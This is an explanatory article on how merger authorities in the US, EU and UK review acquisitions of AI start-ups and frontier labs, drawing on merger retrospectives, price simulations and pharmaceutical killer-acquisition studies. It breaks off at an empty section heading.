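# Can competition authorities judge frontier AI acquisitions and hiring deals?

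## How merger review works and what a correct judgement would be

Merger review, also called merger control, is the part of competition law under which a public authority decides whether a purchase or combination of companies would leave customers with too little competition. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice share this work. The European Commission reviews the larger deals in the European Union, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviews deals that affect the United Kingdom. All of them prefer to act before a deal closes, because stopping a purchase is much easier than separating two merged companies, but acting early means they must base every decision on a forecast.

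When two supermarket chains merge, an authority can base its forecast on years of prices and sales, but a young AI company may have neither. Competition specialists use the term "nascent competitor" for a young firm whose products or research could make it a serious rival to an established firm, though it may have few sales now. To judge the sale of such a firm, an authority compares the future with the deal to the future without it, which is called the counterfactual. The judgement depends almost entirely on the counterfactual, because the purchase removes very little competition if the start-up would have run out of money within a year, but a great deal if it would have become the buyer's main rival. These two cases can look much the same on the day of the decision.

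### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a large cloud-computing company that sells its own AI models offers $600 million for a start-up with sixty researchers, a promising new method for training such models and almost no revenue.

Lawyers on both sides first ask which authorities have power over the deal and then, separately, whether the companies have to report it. In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires the parties to large deals to file a notification and wait. Collins (2026), in *Unit 2. The DOJ/FTC Merger Review Process*, a set of notes for a Georgetown University law course, puts the current threshold at $535.5 million, above which any purchase of shares or assets needs a filing unless an exemption applies. The imaginary deal exceeds that threshold, but the agencies can also challenge purchases below the reporting thresholds and even purchases they have already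 let through. In the EU, the Commission's power depends mainly on the companies' turnover, so the purchase of a start-up with hardly any sales can fall outside it however high the price. The UK has no general duty to notify. The CMA examines deals that companies bring to it and others it picks up on its own initiative. These can include deals in which nobody buys a company, as Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of the start-up Inflection showed in 2024.

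In the preliminary review in the United States, as the FTC describes it, the buyer and seller both file, one of the two agencies takes the case, and the parties wait 30 days. The agency can end the wait early, let it run out, or issue a "second request", a demand for further documents and data that stops the parties from closing. According to the FTC's *How Mergers are Reviewed*, the vast majority of deals proceed after this stage. The filing form does not require market shares or an analysis of competition. For a start-up without a sales record, the useful evidence is more likely to be a memo from the buyer's executives explaining to their board why they want to buy it.

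A second request opens the in-depth investigation. Staff read internal documents, interview customers and competitors, and may question employees under oath. Collins estimates that producing the documents takes roughly 8 to 38 weeks, and that the full process takes 5 to 13.5 months from announcement to final decision. The significant investigations tracked by the law firm Dechert averaged 7.1 months in 2011 and 2012, and 11.3 months from 2021 to 2024. A year's delay matters more when the target is a team of sixty researchers with other job offers than when it is a cement works, because the company may have changed substantially by the time the authority rules.

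The case can then end in four ways. The authority may clear the deal outright or clear it on conditions, known as remedies. These typically require the companies to sell the line of business where they overlap, but a start-up that consists of one team and one method has little to sell. The authority may also prohibit the deal, which the European Commission and the CMA can do themselves, while an American agency has to persuade a court. Finally, the companies may abandon the deal. According to the FTC, some do so once they learn that a challenge is likely, and then no judge or official rules on whether the deal would have done harm.

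### The legal tests

The American agencies can ask a court to block mergers that "may tend to lessen competition substantially", in the words of the FTC Practice and Procedure Manual's *Mergers and Acquisitions* chapter. In *Brown Shoe* (1962), the Supreme Court read "may" in the statute as a concern with probabilities rather than certainties, and set no percentage threshold.

To block a merger in the EU, the Commission must show that it would more likely than not significantly impede effective competition. A lower court had required a "strong probability" when it overturned the Commission's veto of a British mobile-phone merger. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that stricter standard in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-376/20 P* (2023), reasoning that an analysis of the future cannot meet a particularly high standard of proof.

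The British test is whether a merger would cause a "substantial lessening of competition", and the required likelihood rises as the case proceeds. Under the CMA's *Merger Assessment Guidelines* (2026), a "realistic prospect" of harm is enough at Phase 1. Where the CMA puts the likelihood above "fanciful" but below 50%, it has wide discretion over whether to open an in-depth Phase 2. In Phase 2, an independent panel decides on the balance of probabilities, meaning whether harm is more likely than not.

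A threshold near one half looks badly suited to start-ups, most of which fail. Suppose our start-up has a one-in-five chance of becoming a major rival, and that customers would then gain $10 billion. The expected loss from removing it is $2 billion, but an authority that asks only whether it would probably have succeeded must clear the deal. Oxera, an economics consultancy, pointed out in its *Draft merger guidelines consultation response* (2026) that the EU's draft guidelines of April 2026 did not explain how to weigh the size of an uncertain effect against its probability. It wanted the Commission to weigh expected harm against expected benefit.

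The CMA takes into account the loss of a firm that "would have made efforts to enter or expand" and so threatened the other firm, because an established company may improve its products now for fear of a future rival. On that reading, the authority has to show that the threat was more likely than not real and that its loss matters, which is much easier than showing that the start-up would have succeeded. The CMA adds that it need not predict whether any particular innovation will take place, and that uncertainty does not by itself prevent a finding of harm. It uses no numerical threshold for how strong a threat must be before its loss counts as "substantial", so this remains a matter of judgement.

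On 7 December 2026 the European Commission adopted new merger guidelines for deals notified from 1 January 2027. According to EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026), they include its first guidance on killer acquisitions, which are purchases made to stop the target's competing project. The guidelines also contain an "Innovation Shield" for start-up deals that the Commission regards as unproblematic. Euronews' *EU loosens merger rules to help companies become 'global champions'* (2026) reported a relaxation, while The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026) stressed the stricter side, and both are partly right. The shield might not cover our cloud company. The April draft, as summarised in Greenberg Traurig's *European Commission Publishes Draft Revised Merger Guidelines* (2026), excluded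 any buyer that was the largest firm in the market or a "gatekeeper", the EU's label for the biggest digital platforms.

### Two kinds of error

*Price Effects of Horizontal Mergers* (Stöhr, 2021), a review of 52 follow-up studies, sets out the standard distinction between two mistakes an authority can make. A false prohibition blocks a deal that would have been harmless or beneficial, while a false clearance allows a deal that harms competition.

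Almost all merger decisions are clearances, so most of the opportunity for error lies in them. The European Commission reports in *Commission opens consultation on draft of new Merger Guidelines* (2026) that over 99% of its merger decisions in the last ten years were clearances, and about 95% of these were unconditional. These figures exclude deals that the companies dropped before a ruling and deals that never came before the Commission.

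Most mergers involve companies that barely compete, and advisers talk clients out of some of the worst ideas before anyone files, so these figures don't show that the Commission is lax. But they do show how much depends on a few cases. If only one clearance in a hundred were a mistake, 1,000 decisions would include about ten mistaken clearances, which is more than the number of decisions that were not clearances. Some mistakes also matter far more than others, and one wrong decision about a company that would have reshaped its industry could outweigh hundreds of correct decisions about companies like cement makers.

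### Wrong forecasts and bad decisions

The labels "false clearance" and "false prohibition" describe how a deal turned out, or would have turned out, so they are a poor guide to whether officials did their job well. Suppose a competent reading of the evidence gives each of ten proposed deals a 70% chance of doing serious harm, and the authority blocks them all. On average, three of the ten would have proved harmless, which makes those three false prohibitions. Each decision was still right on the evidence, because nobody could have told in advance which three were harmless, and allowing all ten would have led to about seven harmful mergers.

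An authority can also make a decision badly and avoid harm by luck. For example, it might clear our start-up's sale without reviewing the evidence, then learn two years later that the new training method never worked.

A fair judgement of an authority's decision considers what it could have known at the time, given the documents it could obtain, the witnesses it called and the alternatives it considered. Its forecasts as a whole should be checked the way weather forecasts are. Of the deals it gave a 70% chance of harm, about 70% should have turned out harmful. This check is almost impossible for merger authorities because they publish decisions but seldom probabilities. The CMA does not normally put a figure on the competition it expects a merger to remove, and its finding that harm is "more likely than not" can mean anything from 51% to near certainty.

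Even the outcomes of mergers are hard to establish. When a deal goes ahead, researchers can't observe what would have happened without it, so, as Stöhr points out, they have to estimate the price that customers would have paid. Usually they compare the merged companies' market with a similar one where no merger took place. Researchers can use such studies to identify deals that were wrongly cleared, but not deals that were wrongly blocked, because a deal that never happened has no effects to measure. Even cleared deals are hard to assess when the target is a start-up, because researchers can't observe how it would have developed independently, and there may be no company similar enough to compare it with.

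### Risk and deep uncertainty

The numbers used so far, such as one in five and 70%, were assumed. Economists speak of risk when the odds are known, as in roulette, or can be estimated from many similar cases, as in car insurance. A merger of two supermarket chains comes reasonably close, because there have been many such mergers and there are many local markets to compare. Deep uncertainty means that informed people cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on what the possible outcomes are.

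The purchase of a frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, belongs much nearer to that end, as does the purchase of a start-up that might become one. The sixty researchers' method could replace the present way of training models, or it could work in small experiments and fail at scale, and specialists who have read the same papers may disagree about which. Even a good method is of little use without enough computing power, and the money a lab can raise for that depends on how confident investors are several years from now. The staff can also resign, and they may be most inclined to do so just after an authority has blocked the sale that would have made them rich. Finally, nobody knows what the market will be. Customers might keep paying for access to general models, or they might buy AI only as part of other products, and an authority cannot count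 a lab's future rivals before it knows what they will be selling.

Estimating these four things separately and multiplying the results would give an unreliable figure, because they depend on each other. For example, investors pay for computing power when they believe in the method and the staff, and staff leave when funding looks doubtful.

The CMA's guidelines partly address the problem. In young and fast-moving markets, where past data are of little use, the CMA may rely more on internal documents, the number of competitors expected to remain, the similarity of the products under development, and the plans and opinions of companies in the market. This evidence is useful, but memos and opinions record what people in the industry believed at the time. Those people faced the same unknowns as the authority and often had a financial stake in one answer.

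The legal tests assume that there is a probability of harm to be found. Suppose two competent economists study our start-up, and one puts the chance of substantial harm at 20% while the other puts it at 70%. With a threshold of one half, the first estimate means clearing the deal and the second means stopping it, but the threshold doesn't help the official choose between the estimates.

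## What price studies show about the accuracy of ordinary merger review

Since the early 1990s, economists have measured how prices changed after completed mergers, in studies called merger retrospectives. Most cover industries such as groceries, petrol, hospital care and air travel, where products change slowly and there are records of what customers pay. These industries are a sensible place to begin because an authority that forecasts badly there is unlikely to do better with an AI start-up.

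### How a merger retrospective works

Economists can estimate a merger's effect on prices by comparing price changes in affected and unaffected markets, a method called difference in differences. For example, suppose two bakeries both sell bread in the north of a country but not in the south. Before they merge, a loaf costs $4.00 in both regions. Two years later, it costs $4.40 in the north, up 10%, and $4.24 in the south, up 6%. Flour and wages have gone up everywhere, so a researcher subtracts the southern rise from the northern one and attributes the remaining four percentage points, or 16 cents a loaf, to the merger. This works only if northern prices would have moved as southern prices did without the merger. If a poor harvest had raised costs only at northern mills, the researcher would wrongly attribute the resulting price increase to the merger.

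Mariuzzo and Ormosi (2019), in *Post-merger Price Dynamics Matters, So Why Do Merger Retrospectives Ignore It?*, surveyed studies of 68 American and European mergers and found that over 80% gave a single average for the whole period after the merger. If prices rise by 10% in the first year and drop back in the second, that average shows a 5% rise. Yet under American and European guidelines, a price rise was tolerable if new competitors would undo it within about two years. In the ten mergers with separate figures for each year, prices rose by an average of 5.4% in the first year, and the increase had gone by the second. Ten mergers are too few to show that price rises usually fade, but a reported average increase doesn't by itself prove that the authority was wrong to clear the merger.

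### Kwoka and his critics

The economist John Kwoka pooled the American studies in his book *Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies* (2014). His sample had 42 mergers, or 49 cases including joint ventures and airline code-sharing agreements. Prices rose by an average of about 7.2% after a merger. They rose by 7.05% even where the agencies had made the companies sell part of the business, and by 16.03% where the agencies had settled for conditions on the companies' conduct. Kwoka concluded that the FTC and the Department of Justice tolerated too many harmful mergers, that their remedies did little good, and that enforcement had become laxer over time.

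Two FTC economists, writing in their own names, disputed all three conclusions. Vita and Osinski (2018), in *John Kwoka's Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*, criticised the sample and the statistics, and Vita (2018), in *Kwoka’s Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*, responded to Kwoka's reply. They argued that the cases from the 1970s, and the airline and railway mergers, which other federal bodies had handled, revealed little about the FTC's current work. They also objected that Kwoka had given rough and precise estimates the same weight. Vita's most serious objection was that Kwoka had published no standard errors, which show how far an average might be off by chance.

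Kwoka (2017) defended using the older cases and called the usual weighting method infeasible for studies of this kind. He also complained that his critics had ignored his book's chapter on studies of whole groups of mergers. But he conceded that one case did not belong among the forced sales, and removing it cut that group's average price rise from 7.0% to 5.6%. Kwoka thought this was still well above zero, but Vita answered that nobody could tell without a standard error. The evidence on remedies had consisted of only six forced sales and four sets of conduct conditions, and by then Kwoka had conceded that three cases did not test a remedy.

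Vita is right about the remedies, since a handful of cases cannot show that a whole type of remedy fails. He also has the stronger argument about whether the agencies became more lax. Kwoka left out cases that the agencies cleared without a public explanation, and once Vita and Osinski put them back, the share of cleared cases was 50% in both the 1980s and the 2000s. The 7.2% average is harder to dismiss, because the lack of a standard error makes it uncertain but doesn't show that the true figure is zero.

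A bigger problem with the average is that economists tend to study controversial mergers. In *The Effect of Mergers on Consumer Prices*, Ashenfelter and Hosken (2008) deliberately chose five consumer-product mergers that had looked most troublesome for the agencies. Four of the five led to some price increases, and they presented their results as an upper bound on how much completed mergers raise prices. Kwoka's average probably also draws disproportionately on controversial mergers.

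The disagreement over policy has continued. Kwoka's proposals in *Reviving Merger Control* (American Antitrust Institute, 2018) included tougher scrutiny of mergers affecting innovation, strict limits on remedies and more retrospectives. In *Trends in Competition in the United States* (2024), Shapiro and Yurukoglu concluded that the evidence, including merger research, showed no widespread decline in competition and did not justify dramatic changes in policy.

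### The large supermarket mergers of 2006 to 2017

A fairer test would cover every sizeable merger in an industry, not just those that drew interest. *Merger Effects and Antitrust Enforcement* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Stillerman, 2023) came close to this for American consumer packaged goods, such as soup, shampoo and beer. The *American Economic Review* published a revised version in 2026. The study covers all deals above $280 million in which both companies sold competing products in the same area. There were 47 such deals, affecting 129 product markets, and the economists count each market as a separate merger.

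The researchers compared actual prices over the two years after each merger's completion with a projection, rather than using difference in differences. The projection extended the trend from three years of earlier prices, allowing for seasons, ingredient costs and household incomes.

On average, prices rose by just 0.3%, and other versions of the analysis gave estimates ranging from a fall of 0.6% to a rise of 1.0%. But a quarter of the mergers raised prices by more than 3.7%, and another quarter lowered them by more than 2.1%. The merging companies also sold 6.4% less on average and supplied 2.7% fewer stores, so some shoppers may have lost a product they liked even where prices didn't rise.

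Most mergers are harmless and nobody would challenge them, so a small average price rise doesn't show that the agencies are strict. Strictness depends on how bad a merger has to look before an agency acts. To estimate this, Bhattacharya and colleagues built a model in which an agency starts with a rough expectation based on market shares, learns more by investigating, and challenges the merger if its updated forecast of the price rise exceeds a threshold. They then looked for signs of such a rule in the data. If completed mergers become scarce above a particular price rise, the agencies are probably forecasting well and setting their threshold near it. If challenges remove good and bad mergers alike, the forecasts must be poor.

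The agencies acted as if they challenged mergers they expected to raise prices by more than 4.8% to 6.3%, with a somewhat stricter standard for larger businesses. These figures are close to Kwoka's 7.2%, which would make sense if his sample was largely borderline cases.

The model also gives a rare estimate of how well officials forecast a merger's effect on prices. From market structure alone, an agency would correctly predict whether prices would rise or fall 56% of the time, hardly better than chance. With an investigation, it would be right 83% of the time, give or take about nine points. Yet only 59% of the agencies' decisions were right, if a right decision means challenging every merger that raises prices and allowing every one that lowers them. Much of the gap arises because the agencies allow many mergers that they expect to raise prices a little.

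Bhattacharya and colleagues used the model to estimate the effects of stricter thresholds. The main figures in the table are based on store sales, and the figures in brackets are based on a separate survey of households.

| | Present line, about 6% | Line at 2.5% | Line at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of mergers challenged | 7.5% | 30% (30%) | 57% (66%) |
| Share of allowed mergers that raise prices | about 50% (64%) | 35% (56%) | 16% (40%) |
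| Share of challenged mergers that would have lowered prices | very small | small | 10% (13%) |

With a threshold of 2.5%, prices after the mergers that still went ahead would fall by 1.2% on average, or by 0.5% in the household data. The main drawback is that the agencies would have to challenge about four times as many mergers. Loosening the rule would have less effect, because the agencies already challenge so few. Even with the threshold twice as high, the average price rise would level off at about 1%.

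The 50% in the table overstates the problem because it counts any price rise as an error, even one of 0.1%. The median merger in the sample left prices unchanged, and few people would call every merger above it a false clearance. A better measure of serious mistakes is the quarter of mergers that raised prices by more than 3.7%, though even some of those increases were below the threshold at which the agencies appear to act.

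In this model, stricter rules block few harmless deals because the agency's forecasts are accurate. After an investigation, its price forecast is typically off by about 2.5 percentage points, so if it expects a 6% rise, the chance that prices would really have fallen is below 1%. If the typical error were ten points, that chance would be about 27%, and a strict authority would block many harmless deals. The finding that tougher enforcement carries little risk of false prohibitions therefore applies to consumer products such as soup and shampoo, and it may not hold in industries where officials forecast much less well.

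Even for groceries such as soup, the estimates have changed considerably. In a 2023 draft, Bhattacharya and colleagues estimated that mergers raised prices by 1.5% on average and that the agencies challenged mergers they expected to raise prices by more than 8% to 9%. The revisions did not change the direction of their policy conclusion, but anyone using the exact figures should allow for another change of that size.

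### The mergers that nobody can measure

Stillerman, Bhattacharya and Illanes, in a 2022 draft of the same study, described three filters a merger has to pass before it appears in a retrospective. The companies must propose it, the authorities must allow it or fail to stop it, and a researcher must decide to study it. Covering every large deal in an industry removes only the last filter.

When authorities block a merger, no one can observe what it would have done, so false prohibitions are hard to detect. The later history of companies whose sale fell through gives some evidence, but only one case at a time. Bhattacharya and colleagues could not observe this error either. Their data contain ten challenged mergers, and the companies withdrew four of them and completed the other six with remedies. They therefore estimated that false prohibitions are rare by fitting a bell curve to the mergers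 that went ahead and working out what the missing ones would probably have done. The method is reasonable, but ten challenges is a small sample for it.

Companies also abandon some deals before proposing them because they expect a challenge. The Berkeley Policy Institute's *What do the numbers reveal on whether merger policy is ‘too permissive’* describes a 2026 article by Selcukhan Unekbas and four co-authors, who argue that any judgment of how strict merger policy is must account for excessive deterrence. Stricter enforcement leads companies to propose fewer deals and to restructure others. They have a point, but deterrence also prevents harmful deals, and nobody has a list of the harmful or harmless deals it has prevented.

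Companies' choices about which mergers to propose also distort the picture. A merger can be profitable because it cuts costs, which may help customers, or because it gives the companies more power to raise prices. Suppose a deal must add $100 million in profit for the companies to pursue it. If market power will bring in $90 million, they need only $10 million of cost savings, but if it will bring in $10 million, they need $90 million of savings. *Proposed Mergers Where Efficiencies Are Needed Most Might Be the Least Likely* (Metcalfe, Sollaci and Syverson, 2026) shows that, under very general conditions, proposed mergers that add more market power tend to have smaller savings, even if the two are unrelated across all possible mergers. The savings that researchers find in harmless mergers are therefore a poor guide to the savings in dangerous ones.

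### How well simulations forecast prices

Authorities need a forecast before any of this evidence exists, and one formal method is a merger simulation. An economist first estimates from sales data how many buyers of one brand switch to each rival when the first brand's price rises. The economist then infers each company's costs by assuming that it already charges its most profitable price. Finally, the economist calculates what a single owner of both merging brands would charge, given that it would no longer lose the customers who switch between them.

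Early tests of merger simulations found both large overestimates and large underestimates of price effects. *More Evidence on the Performance of Merger Simulations* (Weinberg, 2011) examined Procter & Gamble's purchase of the tampon maker Tambrands. The simulations predicted that prices for the merging companies' brands would rise by about 1%, but the measured rise was at least 5%. *Evidence on the Accuracy of Merger Simulations* (Weinberg and Hosken, 2013) examined two more mergers, one that raised prices moderately and one that barely changed them. Some simulations came close, but overall they overstated the price effect of one merger and understated that of the other.

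*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Merger Simulations* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and colleagues, July 2026) is a much larger test, comparing predictions with outcomes for 101 mergers in consumer packaged goods. The predicted price changes were typically too large, but full simulations were better than market-share rules or simpler approximations at identifying the mergers with large price changes. An authority can therefore use a simulation to judge which of two mergers deserves more worry, even when the exact percentage is wrong. Some of the overprediction may come from selection, since an agency that sees a high predicted price rise will probably allow the merger only if it has other reasons to expect a smaller one.

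The authority and the merging companies often bring rival simulations. Andrews and Ormosi (2025), in *Merger simulations in EU merger control*, collected nearly 1,000 price predictions from simulations cited in European Commission decisions. They found that the Commission and the companies often disagreed over the choice of model, the assumptions and the data. Simulations have become less common in these cases since the late 2010s.

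### What goes wrong with AI labs

All these methods depend on the product staying much the same, as a tin of soup does. Bhattacharya and colleagues follow prices for at least five years around each merger, and in that time an AI lab may replace its leading model repeatedly. If the new model costs the same and does far more, customers have in effect had a price cut, but a researcher would have to decide how large it was. A merger could also do harm by delaying the next model, without affecting the price of the current one.

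Alfano, Carnehl and Stahl (2026) show in *A Sufficient Statistics Approach to Merger Evaluation* that, under their assumptions, a merger benefits customers if and only if it raises the merging companies' combined revenue, even where quality and the range of products change. But a researcher still has to estimate what the revenue would have been without the merger. That is hard for a lab whose sales are growing very fast, and a start-up bought for its research may have no revenue.

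Prices are also harder to find for AI than for groceries. The supermarket study used checkout records from tens of thousands of shops. AI labs publish list prices for developers, but large customers can negotiate their own terms, and many consumers pay a flat subscription or nothing. *Merger Analysis with Unobserved Prices* (2024) shows that economists can sometimes replace price data with information about profit margins and about where customers would otherwise shop. For one merger of store chains, it estimates a yearly cost to consumers of $621 million, or $383 million after the companies sold some stores. This method would not work for a team of sixty researchers with nothing on sale, because the team has no margins or customers. Researchers who study medicines avoid some of these difficulties by following individual drug projects instead of prices.

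The hardest part of studying AI mergers this way may be finding a market the merger didn't affect, which was already hard for groceries. Bhattacharya and colleagues considered three kinds of comparison and rejected them all. Rival brands in the same market may change their own prices in response to the merger. Similar products elsewhere were often part of the same deal, and the results could depend heavily on which ones the researchers included. Comparing regions would have meant dropping 39 of the 129 mergers, because those affected the whole country. AI labs sell the same models almost everywhere, so a merger between two of them would affect nearly every region, and many of the products that might serve as a comparison run on those labs' models. The supermarket researchers instead used each brand's own price trend over the previous three years, but a young AI company may not have been selling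 anything for that long.

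## Drug companies that buy rival projects and stop them

Companies have to test a new medicine in stages, and many of the steps become public. Economists can therefore follow a drug project for years before the drug goes on sale, even if the project changes owners. They have used these public records to look for killer acquisitions.

In the early 2000s, Questcor had an American monopoly with Acthar, a hormone drug for infantile spasms and other rare conditions. Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, later entered development for the same market. Questcor bought the American rights to Synacthen in 2013 and did not develop it. The FTC argued in a complaint that Questcor had "thwarted a nascent challenge" to its monopoly. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma began *Killer Acquisitions* (2021) with this case and tried to estimate how many other purchases were like it.

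### Why a company would pay for a drug it won't develop

In their model, an established company first decides whether to buy a start-up's unfinished project. The project's owner then decides whether to pay for further development, and finally the companies compete with whatever drugs they have.

Suppose a company earns $1,000 million from the only drug for a disease. A start-up is developing a rival drug, which needs another $100 million and has a 50% chance of success. If it succeeds, the two companies compete on price and each earns $400 million. If the established company owned both drugs, it would avoid that competition and earn $1,150 million.

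For the start-up, development is worth half of $400 million, or $200 million, minus the cost. That leaves $100 million, so the start-up goes ahead. The established company would gain only $150 million from a success, because the new drug would mostly take sales from its old one. Half of that is $75 million, which is less than the cost, so the company would stop the project. Economists call this weaker incentive the replacement effect.

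Yet the established company would also pay the most for the project. If the start-up stays independent, the established company has a 50% chance of losing $600 million in profit, so removing the threat is worth $300 million to it. A buyer with no competing drug would value the project at $100 million, as the start-up does, and would be outbid.

In this example, the start-up would continue with any project costing up to $200 million, and the established company would continue only up to $75 million. A sale therefore ends any project whose remaining cost is between those limits. If the established company is better at developing drugs, its limit is higher but may still be below the start-up's. With a 60% chance of success, its limit rises to $90 million and it would still stop this project, but at 70% it would continue.

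A buyer should have less incentive to stop a rival's project when several similar drugs are already on sale, because the new drug would take customers from all of them, not just from the buyer's. The incentive should also be weaker when the buyer's patent is about to expire, because cheap copies will soon take most of the profit.

### What happened to 16,000 drug projects

To test these predictions, Cunningham and colleagues used Pharmaprojects, a commercial database that tracks drugs from early research to launch or abandonment. Their sample had 16,015 projects that 4,637 companies started between 1989 and 2010. Other companies acquired about 22% of the projects by buying the firms that had started them.

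The economists counted a purchase as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project for the same condition that worked in the same way. For example, two drugs for high blood pressure overlap if both block calcium channels, but not if only one does. Nearly a quarter of the purchased projects overlapped.

Companies had openly reported ending only 14% of the projects, so the economists instead recorded whether each project had any development event each year, such as a new trial or patent application. Because any takeover can disrupt research, they compared how activity changed after purchases with overlap and after purchases without it. They also compared drugs of the same age, for the same condition and with the same mechanism, and measured each project against its own past.

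In an average year, 19.9% of projects had a development event. After adjustment, the rate was 17.5% for projects bought by a company without an overlapping drug and 13.4% for those bought by a company with one, which is 23.4% lower. The two groups had similar development rates in the years before the purchase.

As the model predicts, the fall was concentrated in markets with few competing drugs, where overlapping projects were about 36% less likely to have a development event than other purchased projects. In markets with more competitors, there was no significant difference. The evidence that patent life matters is weaker. In one version of the analysis, development fell much less when the buyer's patent had under five years left, but in another, the remaining patent life made almost no difference.

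Drug companies in the study could usually avoid premerger notification if a deal was worth less than $200 million in 2000 terms, because start-ups had so few assets and sales. That threshold rises each year and is now the $535.5 million mentioned earlier. Cunningham and colleagues found that purchases of overlapping projects clustered just below the threshold, while other purchases did not. Only 1.8% of the projects bought just below it reached the market, compared with 9.1% of those bought just above it. The difference disappeared when the economists repeated the test with an imaginary threshold of $150 million.

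The clustering suggests that buyers with overlapping drugs wanted to avoid a review. That is suspicious, but a buyer that intended to develop the drug might also have wanted to avoid a year of questions. The launch rates are stronger evidence, though they may depend on very few drugs, since 1.8% could be one launch among 56 projects.

### How they arrived at 5.3% to 7.4%

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that between 5.3% and 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions. They inferred this range from the gap in development rates, without identifying which deals were killer acquisitions.

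The lower figure assumes that overlapping purchases are either killer acquisitions, after which the project is not developed further, or ordinary ones, after which it develops at 17.5% a year, the rate for projects bought without overlap. The average rate for overlapping purchases is 13.4%, so 23.4% of them must be killer acquisitions. Overlapping purchases are 22.7% of all acquisitions, so killer acquisitions are 5.3% of the total, or about 46 of the 856 acquisitions each year. The higher figure assumes that projects in ordinary purchases would have developed at 19.9%, the rate for projects nobody bought, which raises the killer share to 7.4%, or 63 a year.

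The economists call these estimates conservative because they would miss some of the killing if buyers let projects run for a while before ending them, or were especially good at developing the overlapping drugs they kept. But the economists also attribute the whole gap to killing, so the true share would be smaller if part of the gap had an innocent cause. When they counted only the extra projects that showed no activity after the purchase, they got a minimum of 29 a year.

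The range of 5.3% to 7.4% also understates the uncertainty. The gap of 4.1 percentage points between the two development rates has a standard error of 1.9 points, so its 95% confidence interval is about 0.4 to 7.8 points. The same arithmetic then gives a killer share of about 0.5% to 10% of acquisitions, with the best estimate still around 5%.

Even an exact figure would not show whether a ban would help patients. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that about 13 more projects a year would continue if development did not fall after overlapping purchases. But some founders may start a company only because they hope to sell it to an established one, so a ban could deter them. That hope could also steer them towards close copies of existing drugs, the projects an established company has most reason to buy.

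### Innocent reasons for stopping a project

The effect was larger for start-ups with only one drug, at 12.1 percentage points, than across all purchased projects, at 5.0 points. It should have been smaller or absent for those start-ups if the results came from companies buying several projects, keeping the best and dropping those that duplicated their own work. Delay is not a good explanation either, because the difference between overlapping and other purchases disappeared when the economists left out projects with no activity after the purchase. The difference therefore came from projects that stopped at once and never restarted.

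Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the buyers had wanted the start-ups' technology or staff. They compared the chemical structure of the buyers' later drugs with that of the purchased ones and found no sign that the buyers had reused the chemistry. Only 22% of the start-ups' inventors moved to the buyer. Their average output fell from 4.6 patents in the five years before the deal to 3.2 in the five years after it, while the output of those who went elsewhere barely fell. The economists could not tell which inventors had worked on the abandoned drugs, so the check on staff is rougher than the others. They also found that buyers did not pay less for overlapping projects, although they probably would have if those projects had already been failing.

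A harder explanation to dismiss is that a company that already makes a similar drug may recognise sooner than an outsider that a project will fail. *“Killer Acquisitions” in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, an article from the consultancy Economists Incorporated, raises this objection and points out that buyers with overlapping drugs might stop more projects early yet bring just as many to market. The checks on delay and on single-drug companies do not rule this out, because an expert buyer would also stop a bad project immediately, even if it were the start-up's only one.

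Acquired projects fared worse only where competition was weak. This is the best evidence against the idea that buyers stopped projects because they could tell the drugs would fail, since an expert should be able to spot a failing drug whether it has two competitors or ten. A desire to protect profits explains the pattern better.

Economists Incorporated also objects to the definition of overlap. Patients may switch between antidepressants that work in different ways, and they may not see a pill and an injection as substitutes even if both work in the same way. Such mistakes would put some deals in the wrong group, which would usually make a real difference between the groups look smaller. The article concludes that the evidence is "suggestive, but not definitive". That seems fair, because the study makes a good case that killer acquisitions happen but gives only a rough idea of how often.

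### The European Commission's search for individual cases

The European Commission hired the consultancy Lear to test whether researchers could identify individual killer acquisitions. In *Ex-post evaluation*, Buccirossi, Marrazzo and colleagues (2024) started with every drug-industry deal they could find from 2014 to 2018, including takeovers, licences and research agreements, and then applied a series of filters.

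| Filter | Deals left |
|---|---|
| All deals identified | 6,315 |
| Enough information to tell which drugs were involved | 3,193 |
| Overlapping projects, with the same condition and mechanism | 240 |
| At least one overlapping project stopped after the deal | 183 |
| No apparent technical or clinical reason for stopping | 92 |
| Still unexplained after checks by hand | 89 |

The 89 deals left at the end are only suspected killer acquisitions. The researchers checked about half of them by hand, reading company reports, trade press and technical papers. They could clear only three, whose supposedly abandoned drugs were still in development. For most of the others, they could not tell from public information whether doctors would have treated the two drugs as substitutes, whether the company would have dropped the project anyway, or whether competition suffered. Buccirossi and colleagues concluded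 that settling such cases would require the companies' internal documents.

The 89 deals are 37% of the 240 with overlapping projects, but under 3% of the 3,193 that the researchers could examine. A summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Overview of the Lear Report and the DG-Comp Workshop* (2025), wrongly gives the figure as 37% of all drug deals. Neither percentage is comparable with the American estimate of 5.3% to 7.4%, because this study counts unexplained cases, while the American one infers a hidden motive from averages.

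Only 17 of the 89 deals were mergers or takeovers. Another 37 were research agreements and 26 were licences, although the researchers often could not see what rights the companies had exchanged. An authority that looks only at purchases of whole companies could therefore miss many deals worth checking.

Buccirossi and colleagues also tried to predict which deals would be followed by a suspicious stop. They used LASSO, a statistical method that selects the features of a deal that best predict an outcome. It flagged 19 deals, but when the researchers examined them by hand, the evidence was no clearer than for the deals it had not flagged. The method was therefore little help in deciding which deals to investigate.

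The researchers also reviewed five drug mergers that companies had notified to the Commission, including Bristol-Myers Squibb's purchase of Celgene. They judged that it had assessed the risk of a killer acquisition correctly in all five, and suggested only that it might have designed a remedy better. This is encouraging, but the Commission paid for the study, and five notified mergers are no evidence about the deals it never saw.

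After the European Commission's *Online expert workshop* (2025) on the study, the law firm Freshfields summed up the findings in *The Dark Side of the Moon* as "No conclusive evidence, but close scrutiny expected to continue". An earlier study for the Commission, by Informa Pharma Consulting and Szücs in 2020, supported the American result, finding that companies were more likely to drop a project that overlapped with another of the buyer's projects for the same condition.

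### Newer studies of diabetes drugs and launches

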